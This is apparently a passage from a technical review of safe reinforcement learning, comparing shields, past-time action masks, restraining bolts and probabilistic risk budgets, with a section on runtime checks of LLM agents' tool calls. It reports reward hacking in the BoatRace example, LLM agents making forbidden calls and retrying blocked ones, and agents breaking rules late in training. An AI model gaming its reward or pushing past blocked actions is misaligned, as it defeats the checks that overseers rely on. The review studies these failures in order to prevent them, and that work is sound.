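| Seconds since closing | closed | Y closed | YY closed | May the valve open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | no |
| 2 | true | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | true | true | yes |

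The three rows correspond to the automaton states "closed, 2 to go", "closed, 1 to go" and "closed, free to switch". "Once served_drink_Ann" needs a single stored value, which becomes true when Ann gets a drink and stays true. The computation per step is proportional to the length of the formulas and doesn't increase with how long the agent has been running.

### Learning the best policy under a mask

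As with a shield, the agent needs to observe the mask's memory. Let v be the set of subformulas that are true now. The agent learns on pairs (s, v), where s is its ordinary state, and can choose only actions whose formulas are in v. With m subformulas, v can take up to 2ᵐ values, but the agent's observation grows by only m yes-or-no features.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can learn the best policy that obeys the mask. If two histories end in the same pair (s, v), the mask permits the same actions after both, and each action leads to the same rewards and the same probabilities for the next pair. An agent that remembered the whole history would therefore have no advantage over one that sees only the current pair. The pairs form an ordinary MDP, so standard algorithms can learn on it.

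Like restraining bolts, the proof assumes that the agent's state and the mask's current readings contain everything needed to predict the next state and readings. If guests swap seats and neither the state nor the readings record it, the agent may not learn the best policy. The mask still blocks every action whose formula is false, because blocking doesn't depend on this prediction.

An agent can obey the mask and still act unsafely. For example, it can overflow the tank if the designer sets a limit of 95 litres where 93 is needed. Varricchione and colleagues also assume that the mask always permits at least one action, but their method does not check this, and their example appears to violate it.

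### The tank's mask

For the hot water tank, Varricchione and colleagues give these two formulas, in which "open" and "close" on the right describe the valve's current setting:

```
"open" allowed if:    level ≤ 93  ∧  (close → Y close ∧ YY close)
"close" allowed if:   level ≥ 4   ∧  (open  → Y open  ∧ YY open)
```

The mask's rules are much shorter than a game with 602 states, but Alshiekh and colleagues obtained their limits, 93 and 4, by solving that game. The 2023 paper introduces the limits with "By analyzing the scenario, it is clear", and that analysis requires the tank's flow rates and the three-second rule. In slides by Natasha Alechina, a co-author of both papers, "level ≤ 93" and "level ≥ 4" are basic features of the mask, as if a sensor reported them. The designer has done the look-ahead in advance, and the mask contains only the result. If the real inflow were higher than the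 designer assumed, a mask with these limits could let the tank overflow, just as a shield with the wrong abstraction could.

The formulas can also leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, which the mask permits, and the level rises to 95 in the first second. "Open" is now forbidden because the level is above 93. "Close" is also forbidden because the valve was still closed one second ago, which makes "Y open" false. A third command that left the valve unchanged would solve the problem, but Varricchione and colleagues describe only these two, and the agent keeps a setting by repeating its command. The agent also gets stuck if it closes the valve at 4 litres and the level falls to 3.

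The mistake is to apply the limits for switching the valve to keeping its setting as well. The shield's table gives separate limits, and with them the mask becomes:

```
"open" allowed if:    (open  ∧ level ≤ 97)
                    ∨ (close ∧ Y close ∧ YY close ∧ level ≤ 93)

"close" allowed if:   (close ∧ level ≥ 2)
                    ∨ (open  ∧ Y open  ∧ YY open  ∧ level ≥ 4)
```

An agent that opens the valve at 93 litres can now keep it open until the three seconds have passed. If the tank starts in the shield's winning region, this mask permits the same commands as the shield and always leaves at least one available. It is also less strict than the printed version, which forces an agent to close the valve at 94 litres even if the valve has been open for a minute.

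Varricchione and colleagues omit their experimental results for the tank, arguing that a mask and a shield restrict the agent in the same way and lead to the same policies. Their argument holds for the repaired formulas but not for the printed ones.

The error is easy to make because a hand-written mask comes with no proof that it always leaves the agent an action. Alshiekh and colleagues can prove this for a shield because synthesis removes every state from which the agent could get stuck. To check a mask, the designer has to know which situations can arise. For instance, the designer needs to know the inflow to tell whether a tank that contained 93 litres when the valve opened could contain 95 one second later.

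A mask needs no model if only the agent's own actions can break the rule and some harmless action is always available. The three-second rule and the ban on serving alcohol to minors meet both conditions, because the agent can always leave the valve as it is or hold on to the beer. The limits on the water level don't, because the level can rise before the agent is allowed to close the valve.

### Can a mask do everything a shield can?

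Varricchione and colleagues prove that for every shield there is a mask that restricts the agent in exactly the same way. They construct the mask in two steps.

The first step is to write a past formula for each state q of the rule's automaton. The formula is true exactly when the history so far has led to q. Such formulas exist because an automaton translated from LTL is counter-free, which means it can't count in cycles. For example, it can't track whether the robot has made an even or odd number of deliveries. A temporal logic result from the 1980s provides a past formula for every state of a counter-free automaton.

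The second step goes through every combination of an automaton state q, an abstraction state m and a label l. For each action a, it looks up whether the shield allows a in that combination and joins all the combinations where it does:

```
a allowed if, for some (q, m, l) in which the shield allows a:
    the history leads to q  ∧  the abstraction is in m  ∧  the label is l
```

This second step uses the output of a finished shield, so someone must already have written the abstraction and solved the game. The resulting mask also uses the abstraction's current state as a feature, so the abstraction has to run alongside the agent. Varricchione and colleagues include this feature because an abstraction may not be counter-free, in which case past formulas could not always reconstruct its state. The theorem shows that past formulas can reproduce any shield, but it gives no way to find them without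 a model.

Translating a shield's rule into the past formulas a mask uses also complicates the claim that masks are lighter, because it can make the rule very large, as Alechina acknowledges in her slides. Varricchione and colleagues compare a single exponential increase in the number of states for a mask with a double exponential increase for a shield, but they measure the first against the length of the mask's formulas and the second against the length of the LTL rule.

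The earlier example, in which an agent must submit a code that differs from all the codes it has seen, shows how large a mask can become. With 5-bit codes, a mask that blocks no more than necessary has to distinguish 2³² sets of codes. Its memory consists of the truth values of its subformulas, and m truth values can distinguish at most 2ᵐ cases, so the mask needs at least 32 subformulas. With 20-bit codes it needs more than a million, while the length of the LTL rule grows only polynomially with the number of bits. The growth is again doubly exponential, because the size of the mask grows exponentially with the number of bits and the number of states it can produce grows exponentially with its size. A mask is lighter only when the designer can express the rule in short past formulas, as with the party robot.

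### A bolt and a mask at the cocktail party

Varricchione and colleagues compared a mask with the original restraining bolt in the cocktail party task. The simulated party took place on a 5×5 grid with four guests, and the robot served coke, beer, biscuits and chips. It earned its ordinary reward for completed deliveries. The mask restricted only the action "serve", which was available if, for some guest g:

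```
at_g ∧ ( (holding_food  ∧ not once served_food_g)
       ∨ (holding_drink ∧ not once served_drink_g
                        ∧ (¬minor_g ∨ ¬holding_alcohol)) )
```

Like a shield, the mask requires the guest to be identified before the robot serves anything, and it enforces only the prohibitions. The formula doesn't require the robot to serve anyone, so the masked robot learned to serve guests from the ordinary reward alone. The robot with the restraining bolt could take any action and received the bolt's reward in addition to the ordinary one.

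Both robots learned with Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning, and chose a random available action 20% of the time. Each completed ten training runs of 4,000 episodes, with at most 1,000 steps per episode. The masked robot reached a higher median reward and learned to complete all four serving tasks sooner. According to Varricchione and colleagues, it never broke the rule. The robot with the bolt broke it a median of 164.5 times, or about once every 24 episodes if that figure is for a single run.

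Some of these violations happened while the robot was exploring at random, so they don't measure how often its final policy would break the rule. They would still matter if the robot trained at a real party, because it learns the prohibition by violating it.

Varricchione and colleagues attribute the faster learning to having fewer actions to choose from. Some of this advantage is unrelated to safety, because the formula also blocks "serve" when the robot's hands are empty or no guest is nearby, so the masked robot never wasted time on these attempts. A mask with only the prohibitions would be a fairer test of whether blocking unsafe actions speeds up learning.

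Individual masks of this kind would no longer be enough with several robots. Two robots could give Ann a drink at the same moment, because neither would have a record of an earlier drink. *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from Utrecht University, addresses such cases with a central mask for combinations of actions. An algorithm then splits this mask into individual masks that the agents can use without communicating, and the thesis proves that the safety guarantee still holds after the split.

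### A boat that goes back and forth

The second experiment in the 2024 paper used a mask to correct a badly designed reward. In *BoatRace*, a small test environment, an agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track with a checkpoint on each of its four sides. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for reaching a checkpoint from the correct direction. It can therefore leave a checkpoint and return to it repeatedly, gaining a net 1 point every two steps without completing a lap.

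Varricchione and colleagues added a mask with one formula for each direction of movement. The formula for moving west was:

```
¬(north ∨ west)  S  (south ∨ east)
```

Here "north" means that the boat has just reached the northern checkpoint, and likewise for the others. The formula is true if the last checkpoint the boat reached was the southern or eastern one. These are the only checkpoints after which a boat on a clockwise course has to move west.

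They trained Q-learning agents ten times with the mask and ten times without it, for 200,000 steps per run. They scored the agents by the number of clockwise moves minus counterclockwise moves, with a maximum of 100. The masked agents learned the best possible policy, but the unmasked agents had a median score of 0 because they moved back and forth over a checkpoint.

This is weak evidence that masks can solve the general problem of agents exploiting their rewards. The four formulas rule out every step backwards on the track, so they already contain the solution and left the agent little to learn. Taken literally, they also forbid every move until the boat has reached its first checkpoint, so the program has to treat a checkpoint as already reached at the start. The tank's mask has the same kind of gap, but this one is easy to notice because the boat would never move.

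### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, for instance to book a flight or issue a refund. Several recent systems, including the one in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), check these calls against temporal rules before executing them. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) come closest to a past-time mask in *LEANGUARD*, whose rules use the operators "previous", "once" and "since". They prove that their program executes only permitted calls, provided that it receives accurate data and every call passes through it. In simulated customer service, five models made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect without this check, and none with it. Such a guarantee needs no look-ahead when the rules only prohibit some of the agent's own calls, because the agent can always refrain from a call. But checking only the history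 can't ensure that the agent will finish its task, or that a permitted call won't lead to a dead end. Blocked agents often repeated the same call, and one small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) add look-ahead in *MENTOR* by solving a game in which the environment chooses the result of each call. Their shield blocks calls that would make a later violation unavoidable, and suggests a call that brings the agent closer to completing its duties. On one set of retail tasks, the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 21% to 40%, although the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the look-ahead and the suggestions. Both systems check only tool calls, so neither can prevent harm from the text of the agent's replies.

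## What is guaranteed during training and after deployment?

A shield or mask checks actions in the same way during training and after deployment, because the check doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of safe reinforcement learning requires the agent to satisfy the rule in both phases. A restraining bolt works only through what the agent learns, so its effect has to be judged separately for each phase.

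### Violations during training

An absolute shield prevents all violations from the first step, even during random exploration, if the abstraction is valid and the agent starts in the winning region. In practice, every action must also pass through the shield, and the shield must read the environment correctly. If the hot water tank's gauge is stuck at 50 litres, the shield will let the agent open the valve even when the tank holds 95. Krasowski and colleagues therefore want designers to also verify that the perception system's errors stay within known bounds.

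A bolt gives no such guarantee, and simple arithmetic shows why violations are likely. De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents with an exploration rate of 0.2, or one random action in five. Suppose that one of the four actions in some state breaks the rule, and that the agent already prefers a safe one. Exploration alone then has these consequences:

```
chance of a violation per visit:         0.2 × 1/4    =  0.05
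expected violations in 100 visits:       100 × 0.05   =  5
chance of at least one in 100 visits:    1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰  ≈  0.994
```

At an exploration rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one violation falls to 22% in 100 visits, but it is still 92% in 1,000 visits. More training doesn't reduce this risk while the rate stays the same, because random actions don't depend on what the agent has learned.

An agent with a bolt will also break the rule when doing so looks profitable. Suppose an agent has learned that switching the tank's valve early saves energy worth 3 units. The designer then attaches a bolt that subtracts 10 units for each violation, so switching early is really worth −7. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the true value after each attempt, and later rewards are left out, the estimate after n violations is:

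```
−7 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ
```

This is 0.29 after three violations and −0.44 after four. If waiting is worth 0, the agent needs four violations to learn to wait. An agent that stores its values in a table has to learn this separately for each of the 396 product states in which the valve may not switch yet (four valve states times 99 water levels). A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, so it may need far fewer violations. An agent may also never have an incentive to commit a violation, for example if the forbidden action earns less than the alternatives.

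### Moving the violations into a simulator

De Giacomo and colleagues avoid real violations by training in simulation. Their set-up has three programs: a simulator, the bolt and the learning agent. The simulator sends its current state to the other two, and every real sensor has a virtual counterpart. The agent can serve beer to minors in the simulation until it learns not to.

For this to work, De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the simulator can model "all the relevant evolutions of the world". The simulator has to reproduce what the agent observes, what the bolt observes and how the two are related. For example, if minors sit only at the second table in the simulation, a party robot could learn not to serve beer at that table, but still serve it to a minor at the first table at the real party.

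Virtual sensors can also be more accurate than real ones. A simulator supplies every guest's exact age, whereas De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a real bolt could use a commercial face-recognition service. If that service classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the bolt won't detect the violation.

A shield's guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate the training simulator is. If the shield's abstraction is valid for the real tank, an agent trained in a poor simulation may waste energy but will not overflow the tank.

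Simulated training also offers protection only if the agent stops exploring when it is deployed. If the agent keeps learning in the real world at an exploration rate of 0.2, the calculation above applies to real violations.

### Why a trained agent may still break the rule

De Giacomo and colleagues write that they "do not guarantee the hard satisfaction of constraints even after training". Earlier in the paper, they say that a policy with enough training will, in general, satisfy the rule in the real world, but this is an expectation. They prove only that the agent can learn a policy that is optimal for the combined rewards, and an agent can still break the rule for several reasons.

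The optimal policy may break the rule, either because breaking it yields more reward than following it or because the rule is impossible to follow. De Giacomo and colleagues mention only the second case, remarking, "You can't teach pigs to fly". In both cases, more training only brings the agent closer to a policy that breaks the rule.

Learning may also stop before it reaches the optimal policy. De Giacomo and colleagues ended each experiment after a time limit and describe the resulting policies as generally not optimal. They chose the limits so that training always found a policy that satisfied the rule, so their results can't be used to estimate how often a fixed amount of training would fail. A policy can also earn a high return without complying. If the best policy earns 990 units of reward from the task and 10 from the bolt, a policy that earns the full 990 but always breaks the rule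 still achieves 99% of the best return.

In experiments, agents without shields kept breaking safety rules late in training. Alshiekh and colleagues' simulated car was still crashing at the end of training, although each crash brought a penalty. Krasowski and colleagues found violations on both of their balancing tasks even after learning had converged. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, Pranger and Könighofer report that an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. None of these agents had a restraining bolt, and some of the violations may have come from exploration, so we can't infer from these results how often a finished policy trained with a bolt would fail.

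Finally, the real world may differ from the simulator. Even if the reward is correct and the agent has learned the optimal policy for the simulation, that policy may behave badly in situations the simulator never produced. Krasowski and colleagues cite research from 2018 in which trained agents performed poorly in unfamiliar states.

### Checking a learned policy

De Giacomo and colleagues suggest model checking as a way to find out whether the optimal policy satisfies the rule. A model checker is a program that examines every possible course of events in a model. Once training is over and the policy π no longer changes, the agent has no choices left to make, and only the environment's behaviour remains uncertain. Let x stand for everything relevant at one moment, including the environment's state, the bolt's features and the automaton's state. For a safety specification, the probability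 of ever breaking the rule from x is the smallest non-negative solution of:

```
risk(x) = 1                                       if the rule is already broken in x
risk(x) = sum over x′ of  P(x, π(x), x′) · risk(x′)    otherwise
```

A designer who only wants to know whether a violation is possible doesn't need the probabilities. The program follows every possible transition in the model and looks for a path to a violation.

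Suppose an agent with a bolt has learned to open the valve of the whole-litre tank at 94 litres or below and close it above 94, whenever the valve is free to switch. The checker finds a run from a half-full tank in which the level reaches 96 litres and the agent closes the valve. Three seconds later, the level has fallen to 94 and the agent opens the valve again. If nobody draws water, the level then rises to 96, 98 and 100 litres, and the tank overflows. With a threshold of 93, the policy passes the check.

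The checker can find this run only because it has the tank's flow rates, which the bolt didn't need. If the assumed rates are too low, a dangerous policy can pass the check.

This model may have to be more detailed than a shield's. A shield allows for any choice the agent might make, so its model can leave out whatever affects only the agent's preferences, but a model checker needs information about what the policy will choose. If the agent's decision to open the valve depends on the water temperature, the model must either include the temperature or allow for every command the policy might give at that water level. The second option is simpler but may produce false alarms.

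A designer with such a model could often build a shield instead. Checking is still useful for rules that a shield can't enforce, such as "serve every guest" without a deadline, because a checker can determine whether a fixed policy will eventually do so. A policy that passes also needs no shield at runtime. But the result covers only the checked policy, so any further learning requires a new check. If the policy fails, the designer learns what went wrong but still has to find a better policy. Provably safe reinforcement learning, as surveyed by Krasowski and colleagues, requires safety during training as well, so their survey excludes methods that only verify finished policies.

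### Taking the shield away

A shielded agent can finish training without learning which actions are unsafe. Suppose the agent receives negative rewards for using energy and every value in its table starts at 0. At 95 litres, a preemptive shield always blocks "open", so the value of "open" stays at 0, while the agent learns that "close" is worth −3. If the designer removes the shield, the agent will open the valve, because 0 is more than −3.

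Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens without the shield in a two-player version of the game *Snake*. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision within 15 steps for each corridor, assuming the safest possible play from then on, and blocked any corridor whose risk exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 1% for a strict shield and 50% for a permissive one. Some shields also penalized the agent 100 points for every blocked action.

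The table gives the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its opponent. Each figure is the number of wins in 1,000 games after training.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the agent that had trained without one did best. Penalties for blocked actions helped the others, but they still did worse. With a shield, all four agents won about equally often, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. A second agent, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, gave similar results. When Könighofer and colleagues ran its policies without a shield, those from unshielded training caused fewer collisions than those from shielded training. They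 conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs the shield after training.

Another experiment seems to contradict this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2022) trained agents on six grid tasks for 5,000 episodes each. Some agents had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes and then lost it, either all at once or gradually. In the gradual version, the shield was active at each step with a probability that fell from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of episodes with a violation.

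| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

Here, the agents that lost their shield broke the rule less often than those that never had one. One likely reason is that they kept learning after losing it, whereas the *Snake* agents had to play without a shield immediately. The tasks also gave rewards so rarely that unshielded agents often failed to learn them, which makes those agents a weak baseline.

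Gradually removing the shield produced far fewer violations because the agent could learn from occasional mistakes while the shield still prevented most of them. However, the agent had no safety guarantee after learning. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield only where it is too cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not critical. Removal can also make the finished policy easier to verify, since the check no longer has to include the shield.

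### Taking the bolt away

An agent trained with a bolt no longer needs the extra reward once its policy is fixed, because it uses rewards only to learn. It usually still needs the bolt's automaton, because the automaton's state is one of the policy's inputs. If the party robot's automaton stayed in its starting state, the robot would behave as if nobody had been served and might bring Ann one drink after another.

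The bolt's sensors must therefore also keep working, or the automaton would have no input. Carr and colleagues describe a similar problem with a state estimator, a program that works out which states the environment could be in and passes them to the agent. If the designer switches it off after training, the agent can no longer run its policy, because the policy needs the estimator's output.

The designer can remove a restraining bolt completely after training only if its rule has no memory, such as "the level must stay below 100 litres", because the agent gets no information from the rule's automaton until a violation occurs. Even then, the agent is not guaranteed to follow the rule.

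### The two phases side by side

The table compares the methods for a safety specification. "Fixed" means that the agent no longer learns or explores.

| Method | Phase | Guarantee | Assumptions | What must keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute shield | Training and deployment | No violations | Valid abstraction, safe starting state, correct readings, no way around the shield | Shield and its sensors |
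| Pure-past mask | Training and deployment | No action whose formula is false | Correct readings, at least one permitted action at every step | Mask and its sensors |
| Restraining bolt | Training | None | None | Rewards, automaton and sensors |
| Restraining bolt | Deployment, policy fixed | None; an optimal policy earns the most combined reward but may break the rule | For optimality: learning converges and the simulator is accurate | Automaton and sensors, unless the rule needs no memory |
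| Restraining bolt and model checking | Deployment, policy fixed | No violations, if the policy passes the check for possible violations | Valid model of the environment, including the bolt's features and everything the policy depends on; correct readings | Automaton and sensors, unless the rule needs no memory |
| Shield during training only | Deployment | None | None | Any shield memory that the policy uses as an input |

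## What happens when no action is certain to be safe?

An absolute shield exists only if the agent always has an action that is safe whatever the environment does. Suppose the valve of the hot water tank can stick open. In the safety game, the environment could jam the valve as soon as the agent opened it, and the tank would overflow. If the agent never opened the valve, people could use up the water in the tank. Every state is therefore losing and no shield exists, even if the real valve sticks only once in ten years.

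If the designer left the fault out of the abstraction, a shield would exist, but its guarantee would no longer hold once the valve stuck. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a middle course: model the fault with its probability and keep the risk of a violation low.

### Computing the lowest achievable risk

A probabilistic shield needs the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer either knows or estimates from data. For each action, a program computes the lowest probability of a violation within the next h steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a threshold ε. For a product state s, the recursion is:

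```
x(s, h) = 1                                  if the rule is already broken in s
x(s, 0) = 0                                  otherwise
x(s, h) = minimum over a of risk(s, a, h)    otherwise, for h ≥ 1

risk(s, a, h) = sum over s′ of  P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)
```

The program starts at h = 0 and works upwards, so its running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

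In a simple example, a drone flies past a building in an outer or an inner lane. The table shows the possible outcomes of each action and the resulting risk of a crash.

| Lane and action | Outcomes | Risk, h = 1 | Risk, h = 2 | Risk, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer, stay | 99% outer, 1% blown into inner | 0 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Outer, move in | 100% inner | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Inner, move out | 98% outer, 2% crash | 2% | 2% | 2.02% |
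| Inner, stay | 95% inner, 5% crash | 5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

If the drone stays in the inner lane, it has a 5% chance of crashing immediately. If it survives, it still has to move out, which carries a risk of at least 2%, so the total risk over two steps is at least 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. Moving into the inner lane carries no immediate risk, but the drone must later take the 2% risk of moving out.

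With h = 3 and a threshold of 5%, the shield blocks only staying in the inner lane. With a threshold of 1%, it also blocks moving into it. But the wind can still blow the drone there, where neither action meets the threshold, so the designer has to define a fallback, such as landing or taking the safest available action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with a relative threshold. The shield allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, is no higher than the risk of the safest action. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one action available. However, at δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the lowest possible risk, so the shield would allow a 60% risk when the safest action carries 30%. It would also block a one-in-a-million risk when another action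 carries none.

The horizon has to be finite because even a very small risk eventually leads to a violation if the agent keeps running. A drone that always stays in the outer lane, and moves back out whenever the wind blows it in, has about an 86% chance of crashing within 10,000 steps. Over an infinite horizon, no action would pass any threshold below 100%. Designers can set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery, but a long horizon takes more computation and lets errors in the model accumulate. Jansen and colleagues used ten steps in *Pac-Man*. This was too short to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player, who won 7% of games against three ghosts and none against four.

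### Small risks add up

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows a flaw in this kind of shield. In its example, an agent chooses between a safe action A and a risky action B at each step, and the probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once stays within this limit.

Suppose B breaks the rule 10% of the time. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent can choose A from then on, which keeps the total risk at exactly 10%. If nothing goes wrong, the shield allows B at the second, third and fourth steps for the same reason. An agent that takes B all four times breaks the rule with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

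Each calculation is correct, but it covers only the risk from that step onward. If 1,000 agents take B twice, about 100 break the rule at the first step and 90 of the remaining 900 at the second. Each agent that reaches the second step faces only a 10% risk there, but the group has already used up the 100 violations that the limit permits. A lower threshold doesn't solve this problem in long runs, because a 1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a 63% chance of at least one violation.

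### Three ways to treat the second risk

The review describes three possible responses when the agent wants to take B at the second step.

The shield can allow B again, the option preferred in the review. The shield then needs no record of past risks, and it extends the idea behind absolute shields by permitting any action after which the agent can still meet the specification. However, ε no longer limits the risk of the whole run.

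Alternatively, the shield can allow B only if the agent has not taken it before, which keeps the total within 10%. The review objects that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of earlier risks even if those risks caused no violation. The last point is not a flaw if the limit is meant to cover the whole run, because only agents that avoided a violation the first time can take a second risk, and any violations among them add to the same total.

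The shield can also forbid B altogether. In this example the agent would only lose its one permitted risk, but in other environments a rule this strict can block every action even though safe policies exist. Jansen and colleagues describe a shield that evaluates each action by assuming that the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. At the first step of the example, that shield would block even A, because three later uses of B would bring the total risk to 27%.

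The simplest way for a shield to keep track of past risks is to divide the total allowed risk evenly among the steps, but in the example this gives 2.5% per step, so the shield would never allow B. Goodall and Belardinelli call an even split typically too conservative and suggest carrying the unused budget forward. If B carried a risk of 4%, using it once would leave 6 of the original 10 percentage points. Only 96% of runs would get through that step safely, so each of those would have a budget of 6/0.96 = 6.25%. A second use would leave 2.3%, which is too little for a third.

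The shield subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation, because subtracting future risk as well would count the same risk twice. If it subtracted both, it would take off 2% when the drone moves into the inner lane and another 2% when the drone moves out, although there is only one chance of a crash.

As described, this method can still exceed the limit. Suppose the budget is 10% and an action leads half the time to a state with an unavoidable risk of 16%, and otherwise to a state with no unavoidable risk. The action's total risk is 8%, so the shield allows it. If the agent reaches the second state, no violation has happened yet, so it still has a budget of 10% and may take another 8% risk there. Because the agent reaches that state half the time, this adds 4%, bringing the total to 12%. To prevent this, the shield would have to account for the risk in the state the agent didn't reach.

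### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this difficulty can't be removed entirely. They set two requirements for a shield. It must keep the total risk within the limit whatever policy the agent follows, and it must never interfere with a policy that already stays within the limit. If the limit is zero, an absolute shield meets both requirements. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a five-state MDP in which no shield can meet both.

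In the version with a 50% limit, the agent has an equal chance of being sent left or right. On each side, it can take a safe action or one that is certain to break the rule. The limit therefore allows the agent to take the dangerous action on one side, but not on both.

Suppose the agent is on the left and proposes the dangerous action. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that would have stayed within the limit by being careful on the right. If the shield allows the action, it must block the dangerous action on the right, because otherwise a policy that is dangerous on both sides would always break the rule. But then it interferes with a policy that is dangerous only on the right. The shield can't distinguish these policies because its only input is what the agent does on one side, not what it would have done on the other.

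Heck and colleagues therefore define two shields that each meet one requirement in full. Their example has three steps. The agent can take or avoid a 10% risk at each of the first two, while the third carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The limit is 20%. At the first step, the agent proposes to toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the risk. Depending on what it does at the second step, the total risk will be:

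```
careful at the second step:   0.5 × 19%   + 0.5 × 10%  =  14.5%
risky at the second step:     0.5 × 27.1% + 0.5 × 19%  =  23.05%
```

The optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the coin toss. It never interferes with a policy that stays within the limit, but it may let other policies exceed it. In the left-right example, it allows the dangerous action on both sides. The pessimistic shield uses the higher figure and blocks the coin toss. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in the left-right example it blocks the dangerous action on both sides. In the experiments, it was as restrictive as an absolute shield.

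### Safe shields that allow more

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, fall between these two. Every policy that a saturated shield allows stays within the limit, and the shield could not allow any other policy as well without losing this guarantee. In the left-right example, one saturated shield permits the dangerous action only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. Others permit it on both sides with limited probability, such as up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. For any MDP, a saturated shield exists whenever some policy can meet the limit. There are usually many such shields, and none of them allows everything that the others allow.

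There is no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield directly. Heck and colleagues work towards one gradually, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions. A program then goes through a log of the agent's choices and adds each one to the allowed set if even the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The order matters because allowing a useless risk early in the log can leave too little room under the limit for a useful one later.

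The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it may update the shield only between episodes. Suppose it updated the shield immediately in the left-right example. If an episode went left, the program would allow the dangerous action there because the shield still blocked it on the right, and it would do the reverse if an episode went right. Each update would be safe by itself, but the agent could take the dangerous action in every episode.

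The experiments covered a slippery corridor, a power management task and two drone deliveries, each with three agents and three limits. A shield that only compared each action's risk with that of the safest action often had no effect. In the power management task, it left the risk of a reward-seeking agent at 47.9%, even with a limit of 1%. The shield built from a log kept the risk at 1% and allowed 79% of the agent's choices, slightly more than the 77% allowed by an absolute shield. The gain was much larger in one of the drone tasks with a limit of 20%, where the log-based shield allowed 74% of the reward-seeking agent's choices, compared with 16% for the absolute shield.

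These guarantees assume that the transition probabilities are fully known. They also apply only to shields that see just the agent's choices along the current path. ProbShield, the method presented in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), avoids this restriction by giving the agent the same kind of risk budget as robust shielding. The agent divides this budget among the possible next states in advance. In the left-right example, it would have to declare which side to spend the budget on before knowing where it would end up. The method keeps the risk within the limit throughout training without excluding the best safe policy. However, the agent has to learn how to divide the budget as well as how to act, which Goodall and Belardinelli consider harder to optimise.

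### A price or a limit

Under a reward-based restraint such as a restraining bolt, a large enough reward can outweigh the risk of breaking a rule. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 units of reward and breaks the rule 2% of the time. With a penalty of 100 per violation, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the shortcut still has an expected net reward of 8. The penalty must be above 500 for the expected penalty to exceed the reward. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 1% blocks the shortcut regardless of its reward.

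The difference becomes clearer when the value or the risk of the shortcut changes. The table shows what a well-trained agent would do.

| Shortcut | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 600 | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10, risk 2% | Takes it | Avoids it | Cannot take it |
| Worth 50, risk 2% | Takes it | Takes it | Cannot take it |
| Worth 1, risk 0.5% | Takes it | Avoids it | Takes it |

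Under a penalty, the agent takes a risk whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the probability of a violation. A penalty of 600 therefore stops deterring the agent once the shortcut becomes valuable enough. The threshold's weakness is that it ignores the size of the gain, so the agent can take any risk below 1% even when it gains very little.

Under a restraining bolt, the agent loses expected reward each time it repeats the shortcut, so the total loss grows with the expected number of violations, but nothing limits that number. A shield that evaluates each step separately would allow a shortcut with a risk below 1% any number of times, so only a limit on the whole run keeps the accumulated risk down.

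The penalty also works only if the agent learns the risk, which takes many attempts if violations are rare. If the shortcut has a 2% risk of a violation each time, the agent has about an even chance of taking it 34 times without one, and until the first violation it will see no penalty for the shortcut.

When designers choose rewards and penalties, they set a trade-off between safety and performance, even if they don't think of it that way. In Jansen and colleagues' version of *Pac-Man*, each dot earns 10 points and being caught loses 500. Counting only these two numbers, one dot is worth a 2% risk of being caught. The real break-even risk is lower, because being caught also ends the game and the player loses the chance to earn more points. Jansen and colleagues consider it often undesirable to weigh safety against performance in this way, and would rather optimise performance among sufficiently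 safe policies.

### When the trade is legitimate

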